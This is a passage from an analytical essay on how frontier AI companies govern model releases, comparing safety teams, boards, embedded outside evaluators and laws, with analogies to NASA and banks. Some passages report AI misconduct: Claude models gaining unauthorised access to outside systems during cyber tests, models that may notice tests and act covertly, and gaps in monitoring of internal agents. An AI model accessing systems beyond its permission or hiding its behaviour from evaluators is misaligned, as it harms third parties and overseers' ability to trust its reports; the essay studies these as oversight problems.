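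- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

The second duty matters most for models released between Risk Reports. The third lets the officer object before the company has promised a model to a customer. If the safety team hears about a launch only after the sales staff have signed the contract, it is much harder for the team to persuade the company to change course.

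Giving all of these duties to one person makes it fairly clear to everyone at Anthropic who is responsible. But it also means that the officer helps write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and receives complaints about breaches. Anthropic has added some checks. Employees can report a breach anonymously and choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. The company promises to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

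Informed colleagues provide another check. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final Risk Report unredacted, and staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text, but Anthropic restricted access because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The full report still has far more readers than any board committee has members, and those readers include people who can spot a technical mistake.

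The officer now has more discretion than when the post was created. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, says the first policy required Anthropic to appoint an officer and to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An officer who wanted to stop a model could therefore point to a rule. Since February 2026 the policy has relied more on an overall judgement of risks and benefits, so the officer more often has to persuade others that a particular risk is not worth taking. This suits an officer with good technical judgement and a strong position in the company better than one who needs a rule to rely on.

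### Review bodies at four other companies

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists oversight inside and outside the company among the features that such policies share, but notes that each policy takes its own approach. One clear difference is who takes part in a decision. The table compares the two chains above with the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the last four rows may be out of date.

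| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general authority |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who assess the model and plan the response | Internal councils of Google and Google DeepMind | No body named |
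| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No body named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | No body named |
| xAI | An employee responsible for each major risk | No body named | No body named |

An empty last column means only that the framework does not name anyone whose job is to review a decision after it is made. A board can still overrule management and reverse the decision. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies low scores for board oversight, which fits this pattern.

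Google DeepMind's arrangement is the most interesting of the four because its councils approve plans rather than just comment on them. On paper, this puts them in a stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since a manager who wants to go ahead needs their agreement. But their members are executives and senior staff of the business that wants to release the model. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Microsoft leaves the decision to executives and asks those who recommend a release to argue, among other things, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

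### Safety as everyone's job

Some people who work on dangerous products oppose having a separate safety department because they think it lets everyone else treat safety as somebody else's problem. Engineers build the product and the safety department inspects it near the end, when the worst mistakes are expensive to fix. If every engineer is responsible for safety, they argue, whoever notices a fault also has to deal with it.

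The usual example is Toyota's factories, where an assembly-line worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call for help. If the team can't solve the problem in time, the line stops without anyone having to persuade a committee. OpenAI's alarm procedure is somewhat similar, because researchers are among those expected to pause an activity that they can't show to be safe. Among the companies in the table, xAI comes closest to doing without a separate reviewer, since it makes individual employees responsible for particular risks instead of sending each model to a review group.

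The comparison with a factory is limited because a worker can often see or feel a badly fitted part, while someone using a model to write emails won't discover that it can help design a biological weapon. Testing for that takes specialists, time and sometimes a laboratory, and an engineer with a product deadline is unlikely to organise it unasked. Toyota also specifies what happens after someone pulls the cord. In a company where everyone is responsible for safety but nobody has to write the report, each person can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem.

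OpenAI may have moved partly in this direction. Constantin described senior staff in existing teams taking responsibility for particular dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, and argued that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI told her that its research leaders for these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If so, one person can still combine their findings. Someone needs to see both results when a model is moderately good at hacking and at avoiding its monitors, because it may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone.

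A specialist safety team works better when other employees also have a role in safety. Anyone at OpenAI can raise a concern about a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This lets ordinary employees help without relying on them to do the specialists' work.

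### Restraining the person you report to

Critics object that a team can advise the person it reports to but cannot restrain them. OpenAI's rules support this objection, since the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule or bypass it. A bigger problem than open rejection may be that a team that expects to lose an argument with the chief executive softens its report before sending it, leaving no record of any disagreement for a board or anyone else to find.

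Supporters reply that a chief executive can be held to account for ignoring good advice. OpenAI promises to document the group's conclusions and reasoning, and to publish its own reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them. An executive who overrules the group therefore leaves evidence that employees can ask about, that directors can demand, and that investigators and courts can request if the model later causes harm. Few executives would want to explain why they ignored a written warning from experts they had chosen. This is a serious deterrent, but it depends on the warning being clear and on the executive expecting others to find out.

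They also argue that a safety team that gained a formal veto by moving out of the company could lose the early, informal warnings that made the veto useful. Researchers will tell a colleague about a strange result they don't yet understand. If that colleague were an outside inspector with the power to cancel their project, the researchers might wait until they had a harmless explanation, or ask a lawyer first. The size of this effect at AI companies is unknown, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies to any reform that turns colleagues into inspectors.

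## The case for dividing the power and backing it from outside

Researchers might talk more freely to safety staff who could not cancel their projects. Some writers on AI governance therefore want people close to a model to look for dangers and people further away to decide what to do about them. Others doubt that any body inside a company can resist the company that created it, and want evaluators, regulators or courts to back it.

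### Three lines of defence

Many banks divide the management of risk into three "lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would do each job at an AI company:

- Developers take the risks and have the main duty to control them. Responsibility runs from the head of each research project up to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
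- Risk managers and lawyers help the developers, monitor them and challenge their methods. A chief risk officer answers for this work.
- Internal auditors check whether the developers and the risk managers are doing their jobs. They work for the company but report to the board instead of to management.

An embedded safety team doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it builds safeguards as developers do and tests models as risk managers might. In 2022, Schuett advised against giving technical safety teams the risk managers' duties, since such teams rarely thought of risk management as their job. Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now write the reports that release decisions depend on.

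For a board committee, the auditors are the most useful part of the scheme. Schuett argued that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company. An internal auditor could tell OpenAI's committee that staff had dropped a test for lack of time, or that a report had left out an awkward result. Outside auditors can do some of this, but they often lack context, see the company only at intervals, and may not have access to sensitive projects. In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett conceded that senior managers can also win over their internal auditors, and that the benefits depend on how good the auditors are.

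In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation used the scheme, rising to 96% at financial institutions. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is also little evidence that internal audit alone does so. One survey, which covered 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did, but a recent audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

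Critics of the scheme point out that risk managers see only what developers choose to show them. They also worry about shared responsibility. Schuett quotes Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, who studied the scheme in finance, on the danger that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

### A team that monitors and a board that decides

In their 2025 proposal for AI systems used inside a company, Stix and colleagues give the final decision to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. It decides which employees may use a new system, and on what conditions. An Internal Deployment Team regularly updates the board on what the system can do and on any new uses that staff have found for it.

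The board could check what the team tells it by reviewing daily usage, ordering an outside assessment and, after a near miss, auditing who has access. Dashboards and logs, partly modelled on the controls at financial trading desks, would flag unusual activity, and the software could lock out a user who broke the rules.

Stix and colleagues leave open who would sit on the board, which could be an outside body or a team within a government agency. They suggest that even if the board is not part of the government, an agency could examine and veto some decisions in high-stakes cases. The choice matters because a company can usually dissolve a board it created, but not a government agency.

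Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed a similar division in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which imagines a US government project to build AI that equals or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Developers would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Each report would go to the project's leaders, the internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team, so that no single manager could hold it back. The threshold for reporting an ability would be lower than for a pause, which should give the board some warning.

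Urgent reports would have their own channel, which Hastings-Woodhouse models on CRITIC, a system that US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This suggests that a separate channel can speed up reports, but an intelligence officer who reports a foreign threat doesn't put a colleague's product launch at risk, as an employee at an AI company might.

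### Engineers outside the project manager's control

NASA has run something like this division for about two decades. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigators found that the shuttle programme's managers controlled the budget, the schedule and the technical requirements, so the people under pressure to launch could also waive requirements that stood in their way. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

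NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The people who hold this authority work with a project day to day, but their funding and chain of command are outside it. They can therefore see the work as closely as an embedded team would, without depending on the project manager's goodwill. The manager needs their formal agreement before accepting a significant safety risk. If the risk is to human life, the people who would bear it, or their representative, must also consent.

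When a manager and a technical authority disagree, each takes the matter up a separate chain of command, and NASA's administrator makes the final decision. The manager can go ahead in the meantime, provided the next level up knows about it, so the authority is better able to get an objection to the top than to enforce it.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared the shuttle Discovery unfit to fly because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, because even a launch with a real chance of disaster will usually succeed. Scolese and O'Connor had objected openly and kept their jobs, and their objections made Griffin take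 personal responsibility for the risk.

An AI company could copy the funding rule without changing anyone's formal powers. The board would set the testing staff's budget and their head's pay, and the staff would keep working alongside the developers.

### When each body leaves the refusal to the other

The four-link chain shows how dividing the work could help and how it could fail. In the earlier invented example, a board committee heard about half the dangers that tests had found. Suppose a team with a duty to report, or an internal auditor, raises that share to 90%.

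| Invented case | Found | Reaches the committee | Committee says stop | Stop holds | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Committee and team | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| The same, but each leaves the refusal to the other | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

Better reporting raises the chance of stopping a dangerous release from 0.22 to 0.39. But if the committee becomes half as willing to say stop, the chance falls to 0.19, lower than with the committee alone. The gain disappears once the committee's probability of saying stop drops below about 0.44.

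The team and the directors could each leave it to the other to object, without either neglecting their duty. The team might describe a worrying result in neutral terms, assuming the directors will draw the obvious conclusion. The directors might then assume that the experts would have objected if the result were serious. To prevent this, the company could require the team to recommend for or against release in writing, and require the committee to give its own reasons instead of merely noting the recommendation.

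The company could also let either body stop a release. If the team keeps its figures from the earlier example and the two bodies fail independently, the chance of a stop rises to about 0.45. In practice it would be lower, because both bodies read the same test results and could make the same mistake. Two bodies would also stop more safe models than one body would.

Reassigning duties inside the company does little to help if its tests miss a danger or its chief executive is determined to go ahead with a release. Supporters of outside intervention concentrate on these two problems.

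### Evaluators inside the company who work for someone else

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures and controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model itself. Apollo is not neutral, since it offers this kind of evaluation, but its argument about timing is sound.

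In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the arrangement had begun with the nonprofit METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

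These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement and saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the October announcement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list important evidence it was unable to discuss. Readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

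OpenAI's scheme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or controls. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

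Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another agreement in more detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people, and it takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to examine those models, so the public will learn least about them.

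The Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can complain to the committee about access or redactions. This may be the most important term in the agreement, because the directors who can halt a release will have a technical account of OpenAI's tests that did not come from OpenAI's management.

Critics focused on the assessors' limits. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,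 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the scheme fell short of Altman's promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners breaks down here, because examiners work for a regulator that can restrict a bank's business, whereas METR can only publish, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep letting it in. Even so, a chief executive who expects outsiders to describe a decision in public has more reason to listen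 to the safety staff beforehand.

Another objection applies to every evaluator, however independent. Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Accountants check a company's books against agreed standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. So two competent evaluators could see the same evidence and disagree about whether to release the model.

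### What current rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how their internal governance ensures they follow their own safety frameworks. They must also describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But each company chooses its own governance arrangements, so a framework that left every decision to the chief executive could comply.

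New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that included removing the ban.

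The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the three lines of defence. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility:

- oversight, for example by a board committee
- ownership of the risks, by executives
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer who does not also run the main business
- assurance, for example by an internal auditor

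Signatories also agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves. Signing is voluntary, though it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. This gives a government body the power to stop a model, but that power is mainly useful once the company has put the model on the European market.

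The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, one of the signatories, says they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as a way to keep its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz found that plausible. If so, a company can keep the promise while deciding which assessors to admit and what they may see.

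### Asking a court to block a model

Anthropic wants outsiders to have the power to stop a model in the United States as well. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter the company sent to California's governor on 15 October. Under its proposal, independent evaluators would report serious risks to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could order the company to halt a model's release, its internal use or further work on it. Developers would pay for the evaluators through a state-run fund, so that no evaluator depended on a fee from the company it was judging.

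Under the plan, one party finds a danger, another requests a stop and a third decides, and none of them profits from the release. The plan also gives executives a reason to comply, since an executive who ignores a court order risks punishment for contempt. It could strengthen safety staff inside the company too, because a safety officer whose warning might reach the attorney general has a better chance of persuading a chief executive to wait.

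A court might act too slowly, though. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning, and a judge with no training in AI would need time to weigh conflicting experts. The standard of near-term catastrophe is also hard to meet when, as Cotra says, the science is so young. If judges demanded strong proof, they might hardly ever stop a release, and if they didn't, an ambitious attorney general could use the power to extract concessions from a company. OpenAI sent California its own recommendations a few days later, supporting outside auditors and shutdown controls but not court orders against risky models.

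In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed national legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the overall pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

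Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the companies it regulates, but here the charge is that a leading company wants rules its rivals will find harder to meet. Karpf (2026) had already noted in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

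The charge is plausible for some of the proposals. Under those in Anthropic's letter, large developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, which Anthropic's own policy already requires. Anthropic also has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring either would require little change from it and more from its competitors. The charge is less plausible for the waiting period, which would first constrain whichever company had the strongest model, and for court orders, which could stop Anthropic's models as easily as anyone else's. Court orders also partly answer Karpf, because a judge would make the decision instead of the industry.

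## Does the body that can say no learn of the problem in time?

Directors usually learn about a model's dangers from the managers who want to release it. In the earlier invented example, a board committee was more likely than an embedded team to stop a dangerous release if the committee heard about more than roughly 40% of the dangers found in testing. No company publishes the share that its directors actually hear about. There is a strong case for giving directors the final say if they hear nearly everything, but their independence is of little use if they hear only what the chief executive thinks worth mentioning. Safety staff see the results first, but they overlook some problems, and their warnings may not reach anyone with the authority to act.

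The best-documented example at an AI company is OpenAI before November 2023, because several of the people involved later described it in public.

### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, as Stokel-Walker recalled. The board gave no examples at the time. Most came later from journalists and from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four directors who voted to remove him.

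Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Altman and two other directors were company executives and presumably knew, so her complaint concerns the directors who did not work there. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project. It used GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months.

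Their reply fairly answers any suggestion that Altman hid a dangerous new model, and few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But the reply also shows why directors can't rely on managers to judge which launches are important enough to mention. Management would have had to tell the board about ChatGPT under a rule covering every public release, but not under one covering only new models, because ChatGPT put an existing model into a new product.

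The accounts about GPT-4, the next model, are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review their most capable models before release. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which OpenAI's directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman told them the joint board had approved all three. Toner asked for evidence and found the joint board had approved only one.

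Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved it. According to Hagey, nobody told OpenAI's independent directors until an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4. It later acknowledged that its Bing search engine had mixed in some results from an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them afterwards.

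The account about India is better supported, because Microsoft has confirmed its central fact. The story of the three additions comes from reporting about people on one side of a bitter dispute, though documents could settle it by showing whether the joint board recorded its approval.

Toner could check the claim about GPT-4 because Altman had made it in front of her and she knew what to ask for. The India test never came up, so no director had any reason to ask about it. A right to demand documents would have helped with the GPT-4 claim but done little about the India test.

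Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these worked. She said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has said that his ownership was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

By the autumn of 2023, the directors were getting much of their information from executives who had lost confidence in Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, using screenshots mostly from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Hagey reports that one item concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Altman had apparently told Murati that the legal department saw no need for the joint board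 to review it, but the company's top lawyer told her he had not said that.

The information reached the directors late, in secret, and through colleagues with their own grievances. Sutskever admitted under oath that he had not checked some of the allegations with the people concerned. Directors who get their first detailed account of a problem this way have little time to investigate it, and the chief executive has no chance to correct mistakes.

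### OpenAI's reply and the outside review

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it and that they had acted without a full inquiry. When Toner repeated her complaints on the podcast, Taylor cited these findings.

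The findings concern why the directors acted. OpenAI's summary leaves open whether management told them about ChatGPT, the additions to GPT-4 or the test in India, so Toner's account and WilmerHale's conclusion could both be right. The distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than OpenAI's reply implies. A part-time director with no staff has to rely on the chief executive's word that a safety review took place. Once directors stop trusting the chief executive, they can't tell whether a launch is safe, even if no particular launch worries them.

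These accounts are evidence that a board can have full legal power to act on news and still not receive it. But nobody has shown that better-informed directors at OpenAI would have blocked ChatGPT or GPT-4, or that they should have.

After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Its Safety and Security Committee now receives briefings on major releases. Zico Kolter testified that requests for more data had often delayed a model, which suggests that the committee learns of at least some releases while it can still affect them.

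### What people inside the company miss

People close to the work sometimes know things that the directors do not, as an employee did about the India test. This is the usual argument for relying on them, but sometimes nobody in the company knows about a problem.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Staff had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August, while assembling material to share with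 METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had evidence of the incident in January, before it released Opus 4.6 in February, but nobody looked in the right place until a request came from outside the company. For about seven months, neither the safety staff nor the directors could have weighed the incident, because nobody had identified it. Knowing about it might not have changed the release decision, since the immediate cause was a faulty test environment. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

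Another problem went unnoticed for longer. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that help stop people misusing its models. Because of the gap, the company took a less favourable view, in retrospect, of the risk that someone would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

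These failures occur at the first link of the chain, and they weaken the claim that an embedded team knows what is going on. At a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts, the team knows only what it has looked at, which is a small and possibly unrepresentative share.

### What METR could tell from Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report show how much an informed reader can learn from the kind of document that directors receive. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with access to something important pursues aims its makers did not intend. They used only the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight".

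Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

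That last doubt matters most to anyone who has to approve a release, because a model's good behaviour in a test is little reassurance if a model with bad intentions would have passed too. METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It questioned how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accepts part of this, and lists among its limitations the possibility that models notice tests more often, and are better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

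A board committee can receive an accurate report on time, read it carefully and still not learn of a problem, because the tests behind the report could not have revealed it. More briefings won't fix that, but directors can ask how likely the model would have been to fail each test if it were dangerous, and treat "we don't know" as a reason to wait for better evidence.

A company can leave out something important when it shortens a full report for others. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had omitted from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's directors are entitled to the full report, but a director who read only the public one would have been too confident in the monitoring.

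In November, with much wider access, METR examined the danger that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement could matter more than the shared conclusion, because the threshold is meant to warn people before the risk becomes high.

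Even with access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Anthropic said it had redacted so much of METR's evidence to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but it doesn't apply to the directors.

### Hearing before a decision and hearing after it

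A warning is most useful before customers start to depend on a model. Under their rules, OpenAI and Anthropic inform different people at different points.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases, and any report it requires from leadership | Before or after the decision, depending on when management briefs it or it asks |
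| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Risk Report, management's decision and staff comments | After management approves the report, unless marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic's board | Reports of possible breaches of policy | Every quarter, or promptly if confirmed and a material safety risk |
| At least 200 Anthropic employees | The unredacted Risk Report | Once it is final |
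| OpenAI employees | A summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | On request, with limits for sensitive information |

OpenAI's committee has the broader right to demand information, since the OpenAI framework lets it require any reports the board needs for its oversight. But it must require them from the chief executive or a delegate, and the framework does not oblige the Safety Advisory Group to send its recommendation directly to the committee. The directors would therefore be asking the person whose decision they are checking. Transluce has promised to give the committee its complete findings, which provides another source, but only for the tests Transluce reviews.

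Anthropic's rules depend less on the directors knowing what to ask, since staff criticisms reach the board with every report. At least 200 employees also read the full version, so one of them might notice if a briefing to the board left out an important result. But except in the marginal-risk case, all this happens after management has decided. In each new report, Anthropic must also review whether its decisions since the last one to use important models internally still seem reasonable. This may improve later decisions, but it cannot stop the ones under review.

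Quarterly reporting can be too slow as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. If employees reported possible breaches evenly through the year and the board received those reports only every three months, about 70% would not reach the board within 27 days. Anthropic's duty to report serious breaches promptly reduces the delay, but it applies only after someone at the company has investigated and confirmed the breach, which may be the slowest step. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses.

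Outside reviews have so far arrived even later. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report about five weeks after the model's release. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, which the company had reached more than two months earlier. The two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report. Anthropic asks formal reviewers to comment within 30 days, and says it will try to have their reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. If it succeeds, the directors could read independent criticism while still forming their own view.

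### The records that would settle it

Companies could replace much of this argument with a few dates. For every serious finding about a model, they could record:

- when a test, a monitor or an employee first produced the evidence
- when someone recognised it as serious
- when the committee received it, and from whom
- when management decided on the release, and when users got access

Anyone could use these dates to work out how long findings take to reach the directors and what share arrive before the decision. OpenAI has dated its doubts about Astra to the night of 6 August, but it has not published when the Safety and Security Committee heard about them. It also has not published dated briefings for the two delays the committee requested. Companies could release such dates without revealing anything about how their models work.

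Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. Shareholders may be able to find out more. Delaware law lets those with a proper purpose inspect certain board records, as a Blue Bell shareholder did. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so many more people could now make such a request.

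Board minutes would show only the warnings that arrived, and when. To count those that never arrived, an internal auditor or outside evaluator would have to compare the safety team's log of findings with the papers the committee received.

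## Does independence change decisions? Banks and Boeing

Directors who learn of a danger in time to act may still ask questions, record the risk in the minutes and approve the managers' plan. Advocates of a separate committee or officer assume that people outside the usual chain of command will refuse some risks that managers would have taken. The public is no safer if the committee or officer only records those risks more carefully.

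Banks provide the best evidence because there are hundreds of them, their share prices give a daily measure of risk, and US law forced some to create such bodies when others already had them. Boeing is only one company, but it has tried both designs. Its safety staff could withhold a signature long before its board had a safety committee.

### What US law requires of large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee how the bank measures and limits its risks. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

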